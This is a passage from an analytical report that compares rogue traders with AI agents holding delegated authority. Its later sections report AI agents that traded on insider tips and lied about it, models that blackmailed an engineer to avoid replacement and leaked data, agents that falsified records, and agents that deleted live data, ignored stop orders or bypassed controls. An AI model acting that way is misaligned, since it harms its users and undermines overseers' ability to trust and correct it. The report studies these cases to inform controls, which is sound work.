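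The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but collusion is common enough to matter. Groups of insiders committed about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In a survey of nuclear security experts, however, nobody rated an insider conspiracy as a highly credible threat. Inspectors at Société Générale suspected that the assistant who was meant to check Kerviel had helped him.

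A rule that two people must act together can fail even when both are honest, if the same threat reaches both at once. Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers to open its vault. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage, forced the men to cooperate and stole about £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

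A less obvious weakness is that someone who approves hundreds of proper requests gets used to saying yes, much as Citigroup's trader got used to closing warnings. The approver also needs independent records to check requests against. At Punjab National Bank, a colleague who looked only at an outgoing SWIFT message could have confirmed that it was correctly written, but not that the ledger contained a matching guarantee.

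The cockpit rule is weaker than a vault with two locks because the pilot can act without the flight attendant's consent. The attendant can watch and open the door, but under EASA's current guidance is also supposed to avoid distracting the pilot. An attendant who had seen the altitude set to 100 feet during the morning's descent might well not have understood what it meant.

Even a second pilot in the cockpit may not be able to stop a captain from crashing the plane. BEA lists a 1994 Royal Air Maroc flight whose captain deliberately dived towards the ground. The co-pilot was in the cockpit but failed to stop him. In 1982, a Japan Airlines captain pushed the controls forward with both hands while his co-pilot tried to pull them back.

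Airlines could not solve this by requiring both pilots to agree to every command, because one pilot must be able to fly and land the aircraft alone if the other is ill or refuses to help. A vault that takes two managers to open can safely stay shut in the same situation.

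## How common and how large such losses are

Inquiries into single disasters explain how each one happened, but they don't show how often people abuse delegated authority or what a typical case costs. Banks offer the best chance of finding out, because supervisors have collected their records of operational losses since about 2001. Operational losses come from failures of processes, people or systems, or from outside events, rather than from bad loans or falling markets.

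### Seven trading losses compared

The table gives each loss as a share of the firm's capital where the figures allow it. Dashes mark missing details.

| Case | Authority | Formal limit | Largest true position | Loss (share of capital) | Detection lag | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | Futures arbitrage | No unmatched positions | $7 billion in share-index futures, almost $20 billion in bond futures | £927 million (265%) | 32 months | Officials in Singapore found the secret account |
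| Allfirst, 2002 | Currency option arbitrage | Loss of $200,000 a month; VaR of $1.55 million | – | $691 million | About 5 years | Telephone calls to supposed counterparties |
| National Australia Bank, 2004 | Currency options | VaR of A$3.25 million | Above A$2 billion | A$360 million | 28 months | Junior staff alerted managers |
| Société Générale, 2008 | Hedged trading in turbo warrants | €125 million net for the desk | €49 billion | €4.9 billion (16%) | 30 months | A capital calculation, then a telephone call |
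| UBS, 2011 | Shares and index futures | $50 million net overnight | $11.8 billion | $2.3 billion | 33 months | – |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Credit derivatives | Soft limits on five risk measures | $157 billion face value | At least $6.2 billion | None, as the breaches were open | Limit reports |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Program routing share orders | $2 million gross, not connected to the program | $6.65 billion gross | Over $460 million | Minutes | Staff saw the position build up |

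A formal limit is a poor guide to the eventual loss. Société Générale lost about 13 per cent of the value of Kerviel's futures when it sold them. The same fall in prices would have cost the bank about €16 million on a position at his desk's limit. His position was hundreds of times larger than that, so the bank lost billions.

Whether a firm survives depends more on its capital than on the size of the loss. Barings collapsed after losing more than twice its capital, based on the Reserve Bank of Australia's figure for that capital. Société Générale lost far more money but stayed in business.

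### What banks count

International rules sort operational losses into seven types. Rogue trading falls under internal fraud, which covers insiders' acts meant to defraud, misappropriate property, or evade the law or company policy. The Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* (2003) divides internal fraud into theft and unauthorized activity. Its examples of unauthorized activity are deliberately unreported transactions, deliberately wrong valuations, and unauthorized types of transaction that cause a monetary loss.

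No single one of these categories covers all the harm that people and programs do with delegated authority. The last example excludes unauthorized types of trade that make money. Knight's program wasn't designed to defraud anyone, so its loss presumably belongs under system failures or failed processing.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers losses from 119 banks, most of which supplied between three and seven years of consistent data. Each year, the banks' trading and sales businesses together recorded about 32 internal frauds of €20,000 or more. These frauds made up 1 per cent of operational losses in trading and sales by number, but 11 per cent by value.

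Thirty-two such frauds a year works out at roughly one per bank every four years, at an average cost of €4.5 million, compared with about €0.2 million for an internal fraud in retail banking. Calculating a rate per trader would require knowing how many traders the banks employed. The figures also combine unauthorized trading with theft.

The Committee's figure for internal fraud in trading at all 119 banks is €146 million a year. Kerviel's loss of €4.9 billion equals about 34 years of that. The figure can't include his loss, which would have added about €980 million a year if a bank with five years of data had reported it.

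ORX, an association through which financial firms share loss data, has a larger database. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) uses it to study more than 700,000 losses at 74 large banks between 2002 and 2017. Because more banks joined over time, the paper measures losses against the banks' combined income rather than the number of people. Banks took 299 days on average to discover an internal fraud, compared with 251 days for all operational losses.

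The hidden positions in the table lasted roughly three to six times as long as the average internal fraud. The famous cases may have taken unusually long to discover, or rogue trading in general may take longer to discover than embezzlement, which also counts as internal fraud.

ORX's database has since grown, and *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026) covers 79 banks, 1,292,110 events and €674 billion of losses. Total losses fell to a five-year low in 2025, although technology failures became almost three times as severe. Only members and buyers can see the full analysis by type of event, so the public summary doesn't include the number of unauthorized trades.

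*Operational risk data*, a series on the industry site Risk.net, covers recent individual cases, based on losses that ORX collects from public reports. It includes Two Sigma's altered models and a fine for the bank Macquarie over control flaws connected with fake metals trades. These cases show that such failures still occur, but the series can't be used to estimate how common they are, because it doesn't count the firms and traders that had no loss.

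Société Générale came closer to counting individuals when its inspectors found no similar fraud among 315 employees who resembled Kerviel. But the true rate among such employees could have been almost 1 per cent, since a group of 315 would then contain no offender about one time in twenty. The inspectors also chose the group for its resemblance to Kerviel, so its rate wouldn't apply to traders in general.

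### Which cases become known

Unauthorized trading usually comes to light when it loses money. At the end of 2007, Kerviel was €1.5 billion ahead and still undetected. Suppose a trader doubles his stake after each loss, has enough money for ten bets, and so profits in 1,023 rounds out of 1,024. If his bank noticed only the losing round, it would count one breach instead of 1,024 and conclude that breaches always end in heavy losses. Known cases therefore make unauthorized trading look rarer than it is, and make each instance look more harmful.

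ORX's database has the same bias, because it includes only events that cost a bank at least €20,000. It also undercounts losses from recent years, since banks haven't discovered all of them yet, so Aldasoro and colleagues analyzed data only through the end of 2017.

Firms can also settle small cases quietly. If Kerviel had stopped after his informal reprimand in 2005, outsiders would probably never have heard of his case. Banks report losses to the ORX database voluntarily and anonymously. Anonymity makes it easier for them to be frank, but prevents researchers from matching the database with public reports to see how many cases stay private.

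The number of losses a bank reports depends partly on how well it keeps records. In the Basel exercise, banks that used the most advanced method of calculating capital for operational risk typically recorded 0.20 losses of €100,000 or more a year per billion euros of assets, compared with 0.16 at other banks. The Committee thought better data collection might explain part of the difference.

Larger losses are also more likely to become famous, because courts, regulators and journalists give them more attention. Every loss in the table is dozens of times the €4.5 million average for internal fraud in trading. The average of the famous cases therefore mostly reflects which losses people thought worth investigating.

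This selection also makes controls look worse than they are. Suppose reconciliation catches 99 of every 100 traders who enter false trades, and the remaining one loses a billion. Every inquiry into such a loss will find that reconciliation failed, so someone who read all the inquiries might conclude that it is useless. The famous cases show how a control can fail, but its successes seldom leave a public record.

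### Why the average is a poor guide

If a bank has a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing €2 billion to a rogue trader, and otherwise loses nothing, its expected loss is €10 million a year. Over ten years, about 95 per cent of such banks will lose nothing, and the rest will lose an average of €200 million a year or more. A bank that estimates its expected loss from its own ten-year record will therefore arrive at either zero or at least 20 times the right figure.

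Combining banks' records improves the estimate, but slowly. A hundred of these banks should expect five losses in ten years, but they could easily have three or seven, which would make their joint estimate €6 million or €14 million a year.

Real losses are harder to average because they also vary in size. In the Basel data, 41 of the 10 million losses made up a third of the total. At the typical bank, half of the losses above €20,000 were smaller than about €42,000, while the average across all banks was about €312,000. Averages also vary a lot from year to year. ORX's *Global banks report lowest financial losses in a decade* puts the average loss at €360,718 in 2020 and €231,651 in 2023. Across the whole database described in ORX's 2026 summary, the average is about €522,000.

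Statistical models don't remove this uncertainty. Aldasoro and colleagues applied two standard methods to the same records to estimate how much the ORX banks could lose in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 would be worse. One method gave €57 billion and the other €117 billion.

Banks therefore supplement their records with scenarios, which are imagined losses with estimated frequencies. The typical bank in the Basel exercise had no recorded loss of €10 million or more, and its scenarios implied a loss above €194 million only once in 1,000 years. Société Générale lost 25 times that amount. The comparison is a little unfair because large banks have larger losses, but even ten times the typical bank's figure would have been less than half of Société Générale's loss.

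### Choosing a reference class

Better figures on traders would still leave open which past cases to compare an AI agent with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people attending have paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 per cent if one judges him as a member of the crowd, 10 per cent as a Scout and 33 per cent as a Canadian. There are no data on other Canadian Scouts, because he is the only one. (Strictly, these numbers prove that Alfred paid, since nine Scouts and two Canadians can be only ten payers if one person is both. The example needs a few more payers.)

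The estimated rate of serious harm from an AI agent that trades for a bank also depends on whether we compare it with human traders, automated trading programs like Knight's, or ordinary software that makes payments. The class that fits best, AI agents with trading accounts, has only a short history.

Treating the probability as a degree of belief doesn't help much. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, extends the reference class problem beyond the view that probabilities are frequencies. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief leaves open which facts ought to determine those beliefs. Someone who puts an agent's chance of causing a huge loss at 5 per cent still has to explain why rogue traders should count for more than payment software.

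Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when models make many predictions. Suppose two models forecast which patients will return to hospital, and one gives much higher probabilities than the other for a large group of patients. The hospital can count how many of that group return and identify at least one model that was wrong about the group, which its designers can then correct.

A company with many agents could do the same for minor breaches. If one model predicts one breach a year for every 100 agents and another predicts one for every 1,000, then 1,000 agents should produce about ten breaches a year under the first model and about one under the second. That difference is large enough to start telling the models apart after a year. But if the models disagree about disasters that are 1,000 times rarer, the same agents would have to run for 1,000 years to provide equally good evidence.

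### What the cases can establish

Selection bias doesn't weaken proof that something can happen. Barings alone shows that an employee can cause a ruinous loss without stealing money or breaking into a system. The cases also show particular routes to such a loss, such as offsetting a real position with a fictitious trade. A company can check whether an agent with certain permissions could take the same route, but neither the cases nor that check would show how likely the agent is to take it.

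The best argument for using the cases anyway is that banks already have to plan for disasters they have never suffered. In the Basel exercise, scenarios outnumbered recorded losses above €10 million by about fifteen to one at the typical bank. A scenario based on a real rogue trader has an advantage over an imagined one because official inquiries record what each control showed and how staff responded.

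The main argument against judging AI agents by a reference class is that whoever chooses the class largely chooses the conclusion. AI agents look alarming compared with Leeson and safe compared with payroll software that has run for years without trouble. A broad class can also distract from better evidence. Roth and Tolbert recount how a woman at a Washington club told the historian John Hope Franklin, a member, to fetch her coat. He was Black, as were most of the attendants, but they all wore uniforms and he did not, so she should have known he wasn't one of them. A company that knows an agent's permissions and has records of its behaviour would likewise be foolish to judge it mainly by what Leeson did.

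That objection rules out using rogue traders to calculate any percentage for AI agents. It is much weaker against using the cases as scenarios, because a scenario only has to be possible and specific enough to test. For example, before giving an agent a trading account, a company could enter a fictitious sale in a test system and check whether the position limit still blocks an oversized purchase.

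## AI agents acting on granted authority, 2023 to 2026

AI agents that trade, send email or change databases are too new to have a record like the banks'. Some of the evidence comes from experiments, in which researchers run an AI model many times in an invented situation to measure how often it behaves a certain way, usually with no real money at stake. The rest comes from incidents in which the harm was real, but the public hears only about those that someone reported.

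### A simulated trader with a tip

In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the role of Alpha, a trader managing a share portfolio for an invented firm. Alpha was under pressure to perform and received a tip about an unannounced merger. It could trade on the tip, and it had to report any trade to its manager, Amy, afterwards.

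*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports that GPT-4 used the tip and then avoided mentioning it to Amy, although nothing in its instructions told it to lie. How often it made the trade depended heavily on whether the instructions emphasised profit or discouraged such behaviour. GPT-4 had authority to buy the shares, but its reason for buying them was the problem, as at Two Sigma.

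In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They varied the instructions and the pressure, and compared single agents with teams of three.

| Result | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---:|---:|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Of those, misreported the reason | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Of those, kept up the deception when questioned | 96.5% | 99.8% |
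| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Models that made the trade nearly always hid the reason. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, reasoned privately that it must not reveal the tip, then told Amy that its algorithms had spotted strong potential in the company.

Working in a team made the trade itself more likely. One agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the decision and wrote the report. None of them had the job of checking the others, so the arrangement was only a little like segregation of duties. The agents passed along both the tip and the argument for using it.

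Extra training reduced the share of team runs that ended in sustained deception from 62 to 15 per cent. The researchers trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, and then trained them to choose words more as a small honesty-trained model would. The models are fairly small or old, so these rates don't carry over to the leading models of 2026.

Shkolnikov questions whether such experiments show that a model intends to deceive anyone. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade on the tip and deny it a quarter of the time without trying to mislead anyone. In the original experiment, the prompt also supplied the role and the objective, so GPT-4 may have been continuing a story about a dishonest trader.

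To test this, Shkolnikov reran part of the scenario on two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and varied what Amy knew. The preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she didn't already know about it than when she did. Random choices can't explain that difference, because they wouldn't depend on what Amy knew. But the difference shrank to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen when the question was worded negatively. Explicitly instructing the models to hide the tip raised the preference by 48 and 24 points, compared with giving them only a motive.

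Alpha's reports would mislead a firm that relied on them whatever the explanation, and Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can do harm. The explanation matters more for predicting how often agents will deceive. If the prompt is largely responsible, an agent that has clear rules and is not threatened should deceive less. But clear rules may not be enough on their own. Under what Onyame and colleagues call existential pressure, teams kept up the deception in 80 per cent of runs even when their instructions stressed compliance.

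### Access to email and a reason to misuse it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a wider test in 2025 called *Agentic Misalignment*. In its best-known scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. On his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that models from every developer it tested "resorted to malicious insider behaviors" in at least some cases. Some of the 16 models used access that the fictional company had given them to leak sensitive information to competitors.

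Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, identified two conditions that were each enough to cause this behaviour: a conflict between the agent's goals and the developers', and a threat to replace the agent or reduce its autonomy. In a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, he wrote that he had gone through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail someone. The prompts then worked on the other leading models.

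Critics objected that a model might recognise such a contrived story as fiction and play the expected part. The blogger thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, replies that developers shouldn't want blackmail even in an unrealistic scenario. He thinks the main problem with unrealistic tests is that a model may recognise them as tests and behave as the testers want, but these models behaved badly anyway.

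The results are worrying, but the critics are right that researchers who try hundreds of prompts until one works can't use that prompt to estimate how often agents blackmail people. The experiment shows that ordinary email access was enough for a model to cause harm if something gave it a reason to.

Later Claude models did much better on this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its training after finding the problem in Claude 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, because Anthropic had trained it on similar invented dilemmas. But Anthropic acknowledges that in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A low rate of misbehavior on a known test is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will behave in a job that doesn't resemble the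 test. Training on examples of good advice about difficult questions, in which the model itself faced no dilemma, produced the same improvement on the test as training on the invented dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

In July 2026 Anthropic described several new failures it had found in simulated jobs. Agents altered records, hid a change to computer code and mislabelled a transcript. These resemble the bank cases more closely than blackmail does, since Leeson and Kerviel also kept going by falsifying records. The examples came from a broad search for bad behaviour, so they don't show how common it is.

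### Whether models chase losses

Leeson and Adoboli took larger positions to win back what they had lost. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. Six models each started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30 per cent of the time. A $10 bet returned $9 on average, so the best choice was not to play.

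When every bet had to be $10, each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1 per cent of games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, bankruptcy rates ranged from 5 to 72 per cent. After a loss, models that could choose their stake raised the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58 per cent.

On average the models chased losses, but less aggressively than a gambler who doubles the bet after a loss. The 58 per cent rise is in the fraction of the balance bet, which goes up after a loss even if the bet stays the same. Someone who starts with $100, loses $10 and bets $10 again has raised the fraction from 10 to 11.1 per cent. A 58 per cent rise would mean betting about $14, while doubling the bet would mean $20. The average also counts every reduction as zero, which makes it higher.

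The researchers then gave one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, its freedoms one at a time:

| Rule for the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---:|
| Fixed at $70 | 2% |
| Chosen once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Chosen again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Chosen again every round, up to the whole balance | 80% |

Letting the model choose again after a loss made a clear difference, but raising the maximum stake did not. Part of the gap arises because models with a fixed stake often never started betting. In a second experiment, prompting the models to set their own profit targets raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 per cent, and the models often raised their targets during play.

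The evidence from other models is mixed. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini the kind of investment problem that Krawiec cited to explain why managers keep backing their own choices. The model put $10 million into one of two divisions of a company, learned the results, and then divided another $20 million between them. When the division it had chosen did badly, the model gave it only $4.65 million on average, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave when a predecessor had made the first choice. People in the original experiment gave more to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

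This restraint disappeared in other settings. When two copies of o4-mini decided as equals, they escalated their commitment to the failing division in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one only advised the other. The researchers also cast the model as an executive who had championed a division for over 20 years, held stock options tied to it, and had a divorce and a child's tuition to pay for. In that role, it gave the failing division an average of 69 per cent of the money.

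Newer models have also gambled over longer periods in *KellyBench*, which is named after the Kelly formula for the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run. If a bet wins with probability *p* and pays a profit of *b* for each pound staked, the stake should be a fraction *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b* of the bankroll. For a 55 per cent chance at even odds, that is 10 per cent. A gambler with £1,000 stakes £100 and, after losing, stakes £90 on the next such bet. The stake therefore shrinks after each loss instead of doubling.

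In *KellyBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro went bankrupt in three of its five runs. Kimi K2.5 wrote code for the formula but seldom used it, and once staked 98 per cent of its bankroll by accident. GPT-5.4 mostly staked a steady 4 to 8 per cent, but switched to penny bets in one run. These failures look more like poor strategy and carelessness than a determined effort to win back losses, but an accidental bet that large can ruin an owner as quickly as chasing losses can.

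*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI agents in trading experiments, like human traders, were more likely to sell an investment that had gained than one that had lost, even after accounting for the agents' price expectations. Holding a losing position is less dangerous than adding to it, but both let a trader put off accepting the loss.

The best results come from a company that sells trading agents. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,627 positions that the company's own four agents took in cryptocurrency markets between February and August 2026. About 18 per cent involved real orders. The agents didn't take more risk after losses, and 23 of 24 runs stayed within the limit of five open positions.

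Apart from the company's interest in the result, the main reason for caution is that separate software carried out the trades within a framework set by people. That software could also close a position once the loss reached a stated level, although a configuration flag switched off these closures for 12 days in August. The study is therefore evidence about agents inside controls, not about how a model behaves when left alone.

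### Running a small business

Running a shop tests a wider range of authority than managing a betting account, because the agent has to buy stock, set prices and keep track of money. *Vending-Bench* (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over a long run, so an owner who watched only the first few days would have overestimated them.

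More recent agents still had difficulty with this kind of work. In *AutoVend* (2026), each agent managed 20 simulated machines in places such as factories and campuses, supplied from one warehouse. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules. These results concern competence more than obedience, but a company that delegates spending bears the loss whether an agent is incompetent or disobedient.

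### How often agents exceed their instructions

The most direct measurement comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its user's authorization and turned them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what counted as finishing, and which actions lay outside the instruction. A run counted as a breach if the agent took any of those actions, even if it caused no harm.

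In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose an error in a program and lets it consult an online forum. The agent finds the solution but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. The researchers deliberately left such actions technically possible. An instruction in a prompt, like a trader's mandate, doesn't prevent the agent from going beyond it.

The tests covered four recent models, two levels of reasoning and three kinds of software for operating the models, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the runs. The best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 10.5 per cent, and the worst, which used GLM 5.3, in 26.6 per cent.

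Combinations that finished more tasks didn't reliably commit fewer breaches, and extra reasoning made little difference: the overall breach rate was 19.3 per cent with little reasoning and 19.1 per cent with a lot. In matched tasks, the rate was 17.6 per cent with hostile instructions planted in the environment and 23.5 per cent under ordinary pressures. So a company can't assume that keeping attackers out will keep an agent within its authority.

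Agents that asked the user something before finishing committed breaches in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. Asking may have prevented some breaches, but the researchers didn't randomly assign agents to ask, so the difference could have other causes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep its authority in one of them. Their data don't support this, because they built the tasks from cases where agents had already gone wrong. The true rate in everyday work could be far lower. It could also be higher, because they counted only breaches they had listed in advance and gave each task a five-minute deadline. Longer jobs give an agent more chances to overstep.

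*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified several thousand user reports of failures. About 7.5 per cent involved an agent doing things outside the task, 4.2 per cent involved an agent taking a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and another 1.3 per cent involved an agent bypassing or disabling a safety or security control. A further 1.2 per cent were about agents that asked too often. These are shares of the problems users noticed and reported, so they don't measure how often agents fail.

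Authority can also spread slowly, as agents carry permissions that users gave for one purpose into other activities. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) puts 44 of 695 cases in a separate category for this. Leeson's authority also grew, but Barings gave him the new work, whereas an agent with permanent access to an account can start new work without anybody deciding that it should.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

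The table covers five incidents from 2026 in which companies or users had given agents work to do.

| Incident | What the agent was asked or allowed to do | What it did | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Yue's inbox, February | Suggest emails to delete, but wait for approval | Deleted emails and ignored an order to stop | Deleted emails |
| Meta's staff forum, March | Analyse a technical question for one employee | Posted an answer without that employee's approval | Staff had unauthorized access to sensitive data for almost two hours |
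| PocketOS's database | Routine work in a test environment | Deleted the live database and its backups | Loss of the data until the hosting company recovered it |
| Australian government website, disclosed in September | Research public statistics | Entered non-public parts of the service | No personal records accessed, according to OpenAI |
| A keyboard sale, September | Act without asking each time | Accepted $600 and gave the buyer a pickup address | The owner had expected to approve the offer |

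None of these accounts describes an agent hiding what it had done. However, Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had collected 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and that some of these involved attempts to avoid detection.

Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had tried an agent called OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then connected it to her real inbox, which was much larger. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that her instruction to wait for approval apparently dropped out when the agent condensed the email to fit its working memory. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. The test inbox was too small to cause this failure, so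 the successful trial was little evidence of how the agent would handle her real one.

Jer Crane, the founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent had a login problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports, from Crane's account, that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent had assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

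The agent deleted the data with a token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing website domains, but Railway gave every token full permissions, including the power to delete data. In the terms of the inability argument, *G* was much larger than the token's purpose suggested. As at Allfirst, the resource was neither clearly granted nor clearly acquired. Nobody had given the agent the token for this job, but it was in a file the agent could read.

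Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* blames permissions, the lack of a confirmation step and backups stored with the live data. It argues that a human employee could have made the same mistake. As in the dispute over whether to blame Leeson or Barings, both explanations can be true, because the agent guessed when it should have checked, and one wrong guess could delete everything. Railway's website had given people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API had deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

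Yue's agent told her that it remembered her rule and had violated it, and Crane's agent admitted breaking "every principle" it had been given. Such confessions are poor evidence of why an agent acted, and a log of its commands is a better source. Shkolnikov asked models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could hold a choice that differed from the others. Yet when asked later, the models named different options across runs and gave reasons to fit whichever option they had just named.

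An AI agent at Meta gave a wrong answer on a forum, and an employee acted on it, which gave engineers access to data they weren't authorized to see. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, Meta said that no user data had been mishandled and that the agent had done nothing except answer a question. That is a fair description of the agent's own actions, but the incident shows that an agent can contribute to a breach without having access to the data itself. Futurism also reports at least two outages at Amazon Web Services in 2025 after Amazon's AI coding tool made faulty changes.

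In the keyboard sale, the agent may not have exceeded its authority. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, had chosen "Always" when Meta's Muse asked for permission, but thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta said it would make the prompt clearer. The Australian case, as Mint describes it, is closer to a break-in than to misuse of granted authority, because the model was meant to look only for public figures. OpenAI said the model had struggled to find them before it exceeded its permissions.

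### No known loss on the scale of the banks'

None of these incidents caused a loss close to those at Barings or Société Générale, and as of late November 2026 no AI agent using granted authority appears to have caused a publicly known loss of that size. The legal costs of agents that break into other systems may turn out to be large. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

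The absence of a huge loss is only mildly reassuring, because most of these agents controlled an inbox, a test environment or one person's belongings and couldn't have lost billions. Knight Capital's program was much simpler, but it lost over $460 million because it could trade in a large firm's name. The models that went bankrupt in *KellyBench* lost their entire bankroll, and only its small size limited the loss.

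A loss can also threaten an organisation even when little money is involved. PocketOS's agent deleted a database that the company depended on, and the backups were gone too, so PocketOS needed Railway to recover the data.

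## Applying the banks' controls to AI agents

A company that gives an AI agent a payment card has to decide how much the agent may spend, who will check the purchases and how to stop the agent if something goes wrong. Banks faced the same questions with traders, and companies can adapt most of the banks' controls. The bank cases also show where each control is likely to fail.

Few rules deal with agents specifically. Breeden (2026) acknowledged in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, that existing frameworks did not anticipate autonomous agents. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked that March for more work on agents in payments and markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists risks such as agents exceeding the authority their users intended (*Emerging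 Trend in GenAI*). It also invited firms to describe how they were approaching agents (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026).

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, went further in July 2026 by publishing SAFR, a framework it wrote with banks and technology firms for checking an agent's proposed actions before it takes them. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene. But SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation (Baker McKenzie, 2026). MAS's guidelines on AI risk will cover agents, though Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS had yet to finalise them. For now, companies mostly have to choose these controls themselves.

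### Limits on what an agent can commit

For an agent, a position limit becomes a cap on the total it can spend or promise. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that buys a flight. The user could paste a card number into the prompt and tell the agent to keep to a budget, but then keeping to the budget depends on the model following the instruction. They prefer that the agent buy through booking services that store the card securely and enforce a spending limit.

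South and colleagues take the same view of permissions in general. Plain English is useful for describing a task, but a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different places, so they want ordinary software to enforce precise rules about which files, accounts and tools an agent can use. A language model could translate the user's instructions into these rules for the user to review, although they admit the user may miss a mistake.

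AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, applies this approach to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The user approves a digitally signed mandate, which the agent presents when paying. The payments company Eco explains that the protocol produces a record of approval that a card network or bank can act on, but does not move money itself.

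Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a user can restrict who receives the money, the size of each payment and the agent's total spending. The organisation verifying a payment adds it to all earlier payments under the same mandate and refuses it if the sum exceeds the budget. The rule does not subtract refunds, so the budget is a gross limit. Inventing a refund would therefore not let an agent spend more, unlike the invented sales that could create room under Kerviel's net limit.

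However, the budget covers only one mandate, so a company that gives 50 agents $1 million each has authorized $50 million. Citigroup's limit on each stock similarly allowed an absurdly large total across 349 stocks. The total spent under a mandate also has to include every payment, so if the mandate allows cards from two providers, each provider needs to know what the other has approved.

A developer could also easily set one of these limits wrongly. The specification defines the maximum for a single payment in whole cents, but one of its examples is 100.50, which must be in dollars. The example total budget, 1000.00, also appears to be in dollars. A developer who assumed the budget was in cents and entered 100000 for $1,000 could authorize $100,000. Citigroup's $444 billion order also began with a number in the wrong units, so a company should test each new limit with a payment that ought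 to fail.

If an outside provider enforces the restrictions on an agent, the provider's reliability is what South and colleagues call a "critical point of failure". Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes firms building the infrastructure for autonomous payments largely outside the scope of payments regulation, so a company might depend on a cap that no regulator has examined.

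### Separating the agent from its checkers

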